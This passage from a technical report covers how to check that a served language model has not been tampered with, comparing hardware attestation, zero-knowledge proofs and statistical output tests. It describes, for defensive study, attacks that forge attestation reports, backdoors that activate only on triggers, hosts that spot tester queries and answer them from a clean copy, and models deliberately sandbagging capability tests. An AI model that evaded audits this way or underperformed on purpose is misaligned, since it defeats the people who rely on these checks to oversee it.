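| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the enclave's hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much as the unprotected 4-core machine because it needed a larger machine to provide the same four cores. Its cost per token was about 48 times the GPU's. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the unprotected processor with the GPU.

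If each of the firm's 10,000 questions takes 500 tokens, including the answer, the test would cost about $290 and take 31 days in the enclave, compared with $6 and 7 hours on the GPU. The firm could shorten the test by splitting it between machines, and a protected GPU would avoid most of the delay. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a version with protected GPUs might reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Judging by Cai and colleagues' measurements, it could be much lower.

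The prototype had to use a compressed model to fit into memory, so the design includes another signed statement that the TEE produced the compressed weights from the original ones. The researchers argue that the developer could then deploy the original and treat the test of the compressed version as a valid approximation. That seems unsafe for a model that somebody may have tampered with, given the backdoors described earlier that depend on compression.

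Attestation also does not check whether the scorer is sound, so the TEE will sign a false score if the test has one of the flaws that BenchJack exploited. A developer could run the evaluation many times and publicise only the best result, so readers should check the log for other runs on the same model.

The same method could help governments check each other's models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using TEEs to confirm that the code and weights evaluated are the same as those deployed. But they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

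### Attacks on protected hardware

An attacker with a processor's signing key can sign an attestation report for any software. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained such a key with a device that sits between a server's memory and processor and records the encrypted data passing through. They built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while previous work had put the cost of this equipment at about $170,000.

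The attack works because these servers always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, which lets an observer recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers worked out an Intel processor's key after watching the processor use it once, on a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed off a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own, and ran a language-model application that passed attestation while its work ran outside any TEE.

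Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 MB of memory, far too little for the firm's 14 GB of weights. The newer design handles up to a terabyte. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards TEEs with very low overhead and less resistance to physical attacks.

Researchers disclosed several other attacks in 2025 and 2026. Intel's TEEs are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. DDR4 and DDR5 are generations of memory chips.

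| Attack | Reported | Access needed | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical, under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Theft of a signing key, forged reports |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | Physical, about $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Corruption or replay of protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged Intel reports, theft of keys from an AMD virtual machine |
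| StackWarp | January 2026 | Software on the host | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Interference with running programs |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Software on the host | AMD SEV-SNP | Full access to protected memory, forged reports |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | May 2026 | Software on the host | AMD EPYC Milan | Theft of the secret behind the signing key |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Hardware attack | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Silent loss of data written to memory |

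*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap researchers got a working key in less than 45 minutes. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the company's technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and rules out a fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change the memory encryption in current processors.

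These replies are consistent with how the companies describe their products, but customers who use attestation because they don't trust the host remain exposed, since the host can open the server. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers accept reports only from machines in secure locations, or from particular processors known to be there. The customer then has to trust whoever guards the building as well as the chip's manufacturer. Research designs often have the same limit. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses Intel processors and Nvidia H100s to attest to properties of large models, does not cover attacks on the memory connection or physical swaps of GPUs.

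The software attacks matter more in the firm's case because its intruder came in over the network. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked works every time and exploits the way AMD's chips set up access to memory as they start. It can forge the report that would otherwise reveal the intrusion. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) explains that the StackWarp attack, which doesn't read the protected memory, targets a feature that speeds up the processor's handling of the stack, the memory where a program keeps track of its current work. The researchers' paper, also titled *StackWarp*, describes using the attack to bypass a password check on a protected machine. The attack depends on a setting that lets two programs share one processor core, so an operator can prevent it by switching that setting off.

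Manufacturers can often fix software flaws. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that AMD listed fixes dated August 12 for two more flaws, Mior and Skyfall, but planned to give server makers the full updates only in November and December. During such a gap, a verifier can accept only reports from patched firmware.

The attack on EPYC Milan processors undermines even that precaution. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret seed from which the processor derives its signing keys. AMD uses a different key for each firmware version, but someone with the seed can calculate the keys for patched versions too. The verifier would then have to reject the affected processor altogether.

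In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose enclosing each AI chip in a case that erases its secret keys if someone tries to open it. This would address physical attacks, but researchers disagree about how soon it could be ready. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate six to ten years for custom verification chips and expect open designs like this one to take longer.

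### Changes after the measurement

An attestation report describes what the machine loaded, which may differ from what is in memory an hour later. Battering RAM exploits this gap with a device that behaves normally while the server starts, so the machine passes its checks. Then, "with just a flip of a switch," the device redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The earlier report is still genuine, but it no longer describes the contents of memory.

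Memory can also change without such a device. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. GPUHammer, the attack mentioned earlier that cut models' accuracy by up to 80%, is a Rowhammer attack. A single flip can do a lot of damage. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.02 into about 1,311, which can swamp the contributions of thousands of other weights.

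Error-correcting memory greatly reduces the risk from bit flips. A common scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which can correct any single flip and detect any two. Three or more flips in the same 64 bits can still go undetected. Error correction also doesn't protect against data that an attacker writes in the normal way, because the hardware calculates matching check bits for the new data. It might therefore not have stopped the October 2026 demonstration in which Eclypsium changed a running model through a server's management processor.

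The protected program could also hash the weights in memory every few minutes and include the result in a new report. This would reveal bit flips and other lasting changes, though the model might give wrong answers until the next check. An attacker who can interfere with the protected program, as StackWarp allows, might be able to falsify the hash.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A customer who trusts neither the host nor its hardware can ask for a cryptographic proof of each answer. The host first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, which, like a hash, prevents it from later switching to different weights undetected. With each answer, the host then proves that running the committed weights on the customer's prompt produces that answer.

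The host starts by expressing the model's computation as a long list of equations, known as constraints. Suppose a tiny model has two secret weights, w₁ and w₂, and receives the inputs 3 and 5. Its output y must satisfy

a = 3 × w₁, b = 5 × w₂ and y = a + b.

The customer knows the inputs and y, but the weights and the intermediate values a and b stay secret. A real language model needs billions of such equations. Some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, are awkward to write with only addition and multiplication. For these steps, the proof shows that each pair of input and output values appears in a table calculated in advance.

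Checking every equation would take the customer as long as running the model, and would reveal the weights. The proof system instead combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is about a billion (2³⁰) and the customer picks one of 2²⁵⁰ possible points at random, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

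2³⁰ / 2²⁵⁰ = 2⁻²²⁰.

The host has to commit to the polynomials before it learns which point the customer will check. It also adds random numbers to the calculation so that the values it reveals give no information about the weights.

Producing these proofs takes much longer than running the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a system called ZKML takes about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. A more specialised system, zkLLM, takes just under 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Both systems date from 2024. The researchers still described zkLLM as the fastest in June 2026, but newer designs may be faster.

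At 15 minutes per answer, proving all 10,000 of the firm's test answers would take one machine 104 days. An auditor could save time by asking for proofs of a random sample, but the host must publish all its answers before the auditor chooses the sample. If a dishonest host has replaced 1,000 of the assistant's wrong answers with right ones, it can't prove those answers. A sample of 29 would probably include at least one of them, and proving 29 answers takes about 7 hours.

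In 2024, South and colleagues proposed a framework for proving evaluation results directly. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe it, a developer commits to a model's weights and publishes proofs of its test results, which others can check without seeing the weights. South and colleagues demonstrated this on several kinds of model, including small transformers, but the firm's assistant is 28,000 times larger than the largest of these, which had about 250,000 parameters.

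These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU performs. GPUs round results in ways that depend on the hardware and the order of operations, whereas the proofs require exact arithmetic with a fixed number of digits, so the developer has to convert the model first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the difference acceptable for inference, though the converted model needs its own test, as a 4-bit model does.

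### Choosing between attestation and proofs

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer must trust | The chip makers, their keys, the measured software and whoever guards the machine | The proof system's mathematics and software, and the source of the commitment |
| Measured cost | 3 to 15% fewer tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model | Up to 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model |
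| Scale | Ordinary language-model services, including several GPUs on newer hardware | Up to about 13 billion parameters, one pass at a time |
| Host with physical access | Can forge reports on some current hardware | Can't forge a proof unless the proof system has a flaw |

Of the two methods, the firm could use only attestation on every request. It would have to set this up on new machines, since a report from the breached server can't show what that server ran in the past. Cryptographic proofs are more useful for settling occasional disputes over a single answer, or for auditing part of an evaluation when the host might tamper with its own hardware.

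Proofs also cover less of the deployment than attestation does. A proof of inference takes the model's input as given. If an attacker changes the chat template so that it adds a hidden instruction, the model's answer to the altered prompt will still have a valid proof. The customer has to see the complete input, including the system prompt, to notice the addition. Attestation can cover the template, tools and output filters if they are part of the measured software.

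Neither method checks whether the weights are safe. If someone poisoned the assistant before the firm first hashed it, the processor will sign a report for the poisoned weights, and a proof will confirm that they produced the harmful answer. Similarly, Petrie and colleagues argue that if developers train a model to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, secure hardware can certify its low score, but designing tests that such models can't fool is still an open problem.

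In principle, a proof could also cover the model's training. VeriLoRA, a system for proving one kind of fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds per training step on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different approach could verify the initial training of the largest models and that a working prototype could be ready in about three years, but they list thirteen unsolved problems. A proof of training would expose a trainer who secretly departed from the declared data or method. But if the declared data already included the 250 poisoned documents, the proof would be valid and the model would still have the backdoor.

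## Testing a served model from outside

Most of the firm's customers get neither an attestation report nor a proof with their answers. They can only send prompts, read the answers, and test statistically whether they look like those of the promised model.

The tester needs a copy of the promised model to compare with the served one. If its weights are public, anyone can download a copy. The firm's weights are private, so only the firm or an auditor with a copy could test its assistant this way. The firm would have a reason to run the test if it rented its servers from someone else.

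Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis is

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y.

The tester collects answers and computes a statistic that tends to be larger when the two distributions differ. Testers usually flag the service if a value at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. A test's *false-alarm rate* is how often it flags an unaltered service, and its *power* is how often it flags an altered one.

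### Why honest services differ from a reference copy

A language model picks each token at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can get different answers. Answers can differ even with the randomness switched off. Cai and colleagues set two small models to always choose the most likely token, then compared the answers from several services with those from their own copies. Over 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. The likely cause is the same rounding differences that change scores between repeated test runs. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer tends to change too.

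Differences in hardware can also raise the false-alarm rate of the statistical tests. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the same small Llama model on two kinds of Nvidia chip. A test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% flagged a difference in 14% of trials.

Providers also choose settings that change the answers. The *temperature* controls how randomly the model picks tokens, cutoffs exclude unlikely tokens, and penalties discourage repetition. Many services add a system prompt that the customer never sees. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers usually don't document these choices, and that even the developer of one tested model applies a repetition penalty on its own service. A flag therefore shows that a service differs from the reference copy as the tester runs it, and the difference may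 have an innocent explanation.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test that needs only text from the service. The tester sends each prompt several times to both the service and the reference copy. For any two answers to the same prompt, the software counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

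average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the service's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets.

Suppose two answers from the reference copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and an answer from the reference copy matches one from the service at only 10. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. It would be close to zero if both sets of answers came from the same model. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the tester repeats the calculation many times with two sets of answers from the reference copy.

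With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models that embed a hidden watermark in their text. It also had more than 50% power against a Llama model after 42 steps of fine-tuning, even when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on encyclopedia text. The test nearly always detected when one model had been replaced with another, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of Llama models.

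In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 *endpoints* (services that each offer one model) from nine providers of Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. The test flagged 11 endpoints, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two. This is strong evidence that many endpoints' outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights, but not that 11 were cheating. Zhu and colleagues later found that the test flagged one endpoint in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

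### Ranking one answer per prompt

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest host could look for this pattern. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues sends each prompt to the host only once. The tester uses 100 ordinary prompts and generates 100 answers to each locally with the reference copy.

To score each answer, the software uses the reference copy to rank all possible next tokens at every position from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so a predictable answer scores low. For prompt i, the software then computes rᵢ, the share of the reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random.

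If the service runs the promised model, rᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it runs a model that chooses more surprising tokens, many values will be close to 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly the n values are spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. Perfectly even spacing makes the sum zero.

The researchers compared this test with MMD, giving each 100 requests to the service. They replaced between 0 and 100% of the answers with answers from an altered version and averaged each test's power over these rates. A useless test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

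| Altered version | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Hidden prompt that removes refusals (two models) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Both tests reliably detected the hidden prompts, which affect every answer, but were almost useless for detecting most 8-bit versions. Gao and colleagues had more success with 8-bit models in their own simulations, but Cai and colleagues found that MMD usually had less than 20% power to detect 8-bit compression of a smaller model. For a larger model, the test worked when the 8-bit version gave every answer but did no better than chance when it gave only 20% of them.

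Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a host that knows how it works. Such a host might use the real model to answer the prompts most likely to reveal the substitute.

### Allowing for honest differences

A host that wants to save money without getting caught may send only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies designed API-TAIL to detect this while tolerating ordinary differences in settings. Their null hypothesis is that the service runs the promised model under one of a range of legitimate configurations.

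The tester sends 200 different prompts and uses the reference copy to measure how surprising each answer is. For the token at position t, let sₜ be the surprisal (minus the logarithm of the token's probability). Let Hₜ be the surprisal that the reference copy would expect on average at that position, and σₜ² its variance. The answer's score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

A typical answer scores near zero. Different settings shift all the scores together, so the software uses the temperature that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Answers from another model tend to remain unusual at any temperature, because they contain words the reference copy would rarely produce.

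To set the threshold, the researchers simulated honest services under 16 to 19 configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that would be exceeded in no more than 5% of audits, then used the largest. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one answer in 740 would score above 3, so 200 honest answers would usually contain none. The thresholds are higher because they allow for different settings.

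Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised, 17 of them Qwen3.8-27B and 9 Gemma-4-31B. They judged this from the providers' documentation and a short check of the settings, so the 26 could include an endpoint whose provider lied about its model. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from a local copy of the promised model. The table gives the power when 10% of the 200 answers came from the substitute.

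| Promised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
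| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the promised model. With short answers, the threshold was 7, so at least 8 of the roughly 20 substituted answers had to look unusual, assuming none of the genuine answers did. Doubling the number of requests raised power from 33% to 62% for one provider's version and from 42% to 71% for the other's. But for long answers from the developer's own service, power never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of 400 answers. The same model from another provider was much easier to detect, so how a substitute is served can matter as much as which model it is.

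An audit costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. When Mei and colleagues required the rank test and MMD to tolerate the same configurations, neither had any power against 10% substitution on short answers. This is consistent with the earlier results, which assumed that the tester knew the service's settings.

A tester using API-TAIL has to decide which differences are legitimate. The researchers counted repetition penalties as legitimate; otherwise, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service would have been 26.9%. They also accepted 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the test tolerates some compression. That is reasonable for a customer who wants roughly the promised quality, but some of the backdoors described earlier appear only after compression. The test did flag one service that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of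 audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

### Other clues in the answers

Cai and colleagues also tried simpler methods. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but they did no better than guessing when one model was a compressed version of the other. When asked what they were, models could give their family name, such as "Gemma", but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make a model give a false identity.

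Benchmarks did little to detect compression. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A host can also hide a larger drop by not disclosing the sampling temperature, since a high temperature lowers scores too.

The most informative data were the probabilities a model assigned to its tokens. These differ between versions of a model even when the text is the same, though they also vary somewhat with hardware and software. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed didn't return these probabilities, and the others returned them for at most 20 tokens at each position. A host can avoid this check by withholding the probabilities.

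### Rerunning a sample of answers

If the host cooperates, it can log prompts and answers, and a verifier with a reference copy of the model can check a random sample by rerunning them on the copy. Even an honest host's results won't match exactly, so the verifier has to distinguish rounding errors from a real change to the model.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the numbers inside the model instead of its words. While the model writes, the host's software records the 128 largest values in the last layer's output once for every 32 tokens, and compresses each set into 258 bytes. For the firm's 10,000 test answers, at 500 tokens each, the records would take up about 41 MB.

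The verifier runs the prompt and finished answer through the reference copy and compares the same 128 values. Checking is much faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time. *INTELLECT-2 (2025)*, which describes using TOPLOC to check work by untrusted computers, reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster.

The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Computers store these numbers as an exponent, which gives the rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the digits. Ong and colleagues took 2,000 answers and compared the values computed at the 2,048th token during generation with those computed during checking. Among the 128 largest values, 99.5% of the exponents matched exactly, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096. The verifier accepts an answer if at most 38 of the 128 exponents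 differ and the differences in the mantissas are small.

In experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the host and verifier used different chips. However, the researchers chose the thresholds after studying the errors in honest runs, which partly explains why those runs raised no false alarms. A new chip or software version could produce larger errors.

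A matching TOPLOC record shows that someone ran the reference model over the answer, but not that the model wrote it. If a host added a malicious line to a program the model had written, then ran the reference model over the altered program to produce the record, the verifier's values would still match. *INTELLECT-2* therefore needs its separate check on how the tokens were chosen.

*DiFR (2025)* distinguishes between checking whether answers fit a model's distribution and checking them against a shared *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Suppose the model gives "sort" a probability of 60% and "order" 40%, numbers below 0.6 select "sort", and the next random number is 0.3. The host should then have written "sort". A checker without the seed would find "order" plausible, but a checker with the seed would find it suspicious, because rounding could change the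 choice only if the random number were very close to 0.6. A shared seed can therefore provide evidence from a single answer, whereas a distribution test needs many.

### When only triggered requests are altered

Suppose the host alters a fraction q of its answers and the verifier can recognise every altered answer. If the verifier reruns n randomly chosen answers, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is

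1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The calculation is the same as for random test questions that might contain a trigger. The host must not know in advance which answers the verifier will check. *INTELLECT-2* combines such sampling with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. This should deter a host that wants to save money, because it would have to substitute many answers to save much.

An intruder who wants one customer's credentials may need to alter only a few answers. In the earlier example, the trigger appears in one in 100,000 requests overall (q = 0.00001), so rerunning 10,000 answers has only a 9.5% chance of finding an altered one, and a 95% chance requires rerunning about 300,000. But if the trigger appears in half of one customer's requests, rerunning five of that customer's answers has a 97% chance of finding an altered one. Verifiers should therefore sample each customer's requests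 separately. Customers should also keep their own copies of the answers, since a dishonest host could leave altered ones out of its log.

Comparing internal values could do better than this formula if the intruder changed the weights. Fine-tuning a backdoor into the assistant would probably shift those values on ordinary requests too, even when the answers looked normal. But if the intruder edited only a few neurons that stay almost inactive until the trigger appears, as in the Lazarus attack, the shift might be within the tolerance for rounding errors. If the host uses the clean model for every request without the trigger, the values on ordinary requests will not differ at all beyond rounding errors.

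### Queries that reveal themselves

A tester can reduce the number of queries by choosing ones whose answers are especially likely to change if someone tampers with the model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can backfire, because a dishonest host that recognises such a query can answer it from a clean copy and keep serving the altered model to everyone else.

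A query's sensitivity is the probability that its answer changes under a modification drawn at random from some specified range. Hoque and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the tester's queries and ordinary queries is at least the average sensitivity of the tester's queries minus that of ordinary queries.

This is because we can draw one query of each kind so that the two are identical with probability 1 − t, the highest probability possible. Identical queries have equal sensitivities, and the sensitivities of different queries differ by at most 1. Since the two queries differ with probability t, the average sensitivities differ by at most t, so Δ ≤ t.

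If a query is equally likely to be the tester's or an ordinary one, the best possible guesser identifies which it is with probability (1 + t)/2, which is at least (1 + Δ)/2. For example, if tampering changes the answers to 49.4% of the tester's queries and 7.1% of ordinary ones, Δ is 0.423 and the best guesser is right at least 71.1% of the time.

The researchers then measured how well a host could recognise test queries from five published methods. The last column gives how many queries a tester would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers, if the host used a clean copy of the model to answer every query it recognised. A tester using ordinary queries would need 221, even though the host mistook a few of them for test queries.

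| Method | Δ | Guaranteed accuracy of the best guesser | Test queries recognised | Ordinary queries mistaken for test queries | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 0.387 | 69.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 0.423 | 71.1% | 100% | 0.0% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 0.059 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 0.223 | 61.1% | 98.1% | 1.0% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 0.137 | 56.9% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 2,589 |

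These rates assume that the host knows which method the tester uses. When the host knew only the other four methods, it still recognised at least 98% of queries from IBSF, SDBF and SSF, but only 54% from PublicCheck and 66% from MiSentry. In the mismatch that most favoured the tester, 66 PublicCheck queries were enough.

Sensitivity explains only part of this. SSF has the smallest Δ, yet the host recognised nearly all its queries, probably because the method leaves other traces in them. A better method could remove those traces but would still be subject to the bound. The researchers' own attempt at such a method, MAZE, cut the recognition rate to 60%. But tampering changed the answers to only 7.2% of the queries that MAZE successfully modified, barely more than for ordinary queries.

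All the experiments used image classifiers that return only a label, so the recognition rates may not apply to language models. The bound, however, applies to any kind of query. Similar methods exist for language models, but Hoque and colleagues did not test them. Their results support using ordinary prompts, as the rank test and API-TAIL do, even though this takes more requests.

A host may recognise a tester even when the prompts are worded like ordinary requests. Hoque and colleagues note that a real provider could also use a customer's account history and the timing of requests to identify tests. Cai and colleagues describe a host that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends them to the real model. The tester should therefore draw prompts from real use and send them from several ordinary accounts, mixed in with normal work.

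### Three faults in Anthropic's service

A change in how a model is served can be hard to detect even when nobody is trying to hide it, as with the three serving faults that Anthropic described in September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long prompts. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on August 29 made it much more common. About 30% of people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same server.

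The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English question might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. The third was in the software that picks out the most likely tokens. Two parts of the calculation used different precision and sometimes produced different results for which token was most likely, which could drop that token from the list. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024, and removing it in August 2025 exposed another bug that it had been hiding. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

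Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that could have helped them reproduce the faults. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which made it hard to trace users' reports to a cause.

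Outside testers couldn't have compared the service with a reference copy, because Claude's weights are private. They could have compared its answers with ones they had saved earlier, a use Gao and colleagues suggest for their test. This would reveal a change but not its cause, and it might also flag an announced update.

Even with a reference copy, a test like API-TAIL would probably have missed the first fault in its early weeks. At a rate of 0.8%, only one or two of 200 answers would have come from the wrong servers, which is below all of the test's thresholds. Sticky routing makes detection harder because a tester might reach only healthy servers. The stray Thai characters would have been easier to detect, since a reference copy would give them a very low probability. Checking TOPLOC's records might have missed the second and third faults if the errors arose only when the software chose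 a token, after the last layer had produced the values that TOPLOC compares.

### Which substitutions outside tests can catch

Outside tests are best at detecting a different model that writes many of the answers. A few hundred ordinary prompts will usually reveal a model from another family, even if it handles only a tenth of the requests. They can also reveal a hidden prompt that changes every answer and, if the tester knows the service's settings, often 4-bit compression. They may miss an 8-bit version or the previous release of the same model.

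Such a test might have exposed the 53-hour swap of a hosted DeepSeek model, because the substitute had lost its safety refusals. A tester with the original weights could have included prompts that the original refuses and compared the answers. A weekly audit at a random time would have had about a 32% chance of falling within those 53 hours, while at least two daily audits would have fallen within them.

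Testing a model's answers can't detect tampering if the host gives the tester only answers from the clean model. The host might use the altered model only for certain customers, or only for requests that contain a secret trigger, and the tester's sample would then exactly follow the distribution expected from the promised model. To detect this, the tester needs the affected customers' records or evidence from the machines, such as an attestation report. An outside test also can't reveal poisoning from before the model's release, because the reference copy has the same backdoor.

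## Rechecking a model after a suspected breach

The firm now has a breached server and a coding assistant that the intruder may have altered. It should start with records that the intruder could not reach and use them to check everything else. It should leave new tests until last, because a score on the 10,000 questions would mean little until the firm knew which file it had tested and whether the test machine was clean.

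### Official guidance on recovery

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the general US guide to handling a security breach, advises organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to fix the cause of the breach before putting restored systems back into service. If the attacker is highly skilled and investigators don't know all of the attacker's methods, the organisation may have to replace the hardware.

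NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, applies the same framework to AI. Recovery can mean restoring a backup, returning to an older version or, in the most complicated cases, retraining the model completely. For AI used in cyber defence, the draft recommends testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning. It also recommends confirming that a restored system has its expected accuracy and false-alarm rate before declaring that it is working normally. That check is reliable only if the machines measuring the accuracy are sound, which the firm can't take for granted.

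In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise developers to preserve the weights and the evaluation and deployment environments for investigators, and to confirm that monitoring, logging and shutdown systems work before restarting. This advice is closer to what the firm needs because it covers some of the checking systems as well as the model. But the practices concern AI agents that act without instructions, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count a deliberately backdoored model's actions as instructed. The practices therefore largely don't cover a tampered assistant.

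NIST plans to adapt its general incident-response guide for AI. According to a NIST workshop report quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI.

In their report on tampering for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write voluntary security frameworks for AI integrity. They also recommend exercises in which government teams attack AI infrastructure and private companies try to poison frontier models, a centre where developers and security agencies share threat information, and new government research programmes on detecting and controlling subverted models. These policies would take years to help anyone, but a firm that has already had a breach can use the report's technical advice on auditing infrastructure, data and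 models.

### Preserving the evidence

The firm should first disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on, since a shutdown would erase any change made only in memory. Investigators should then copy the memory of the main processor and the GPU, from outside the breached operating system if the hardware allows it. After that, they can shut the server down and use a clean machine to copy its whole disk. If they hash each copy and store the hashes elsewhere, they can show later that nobody has changed the copies.

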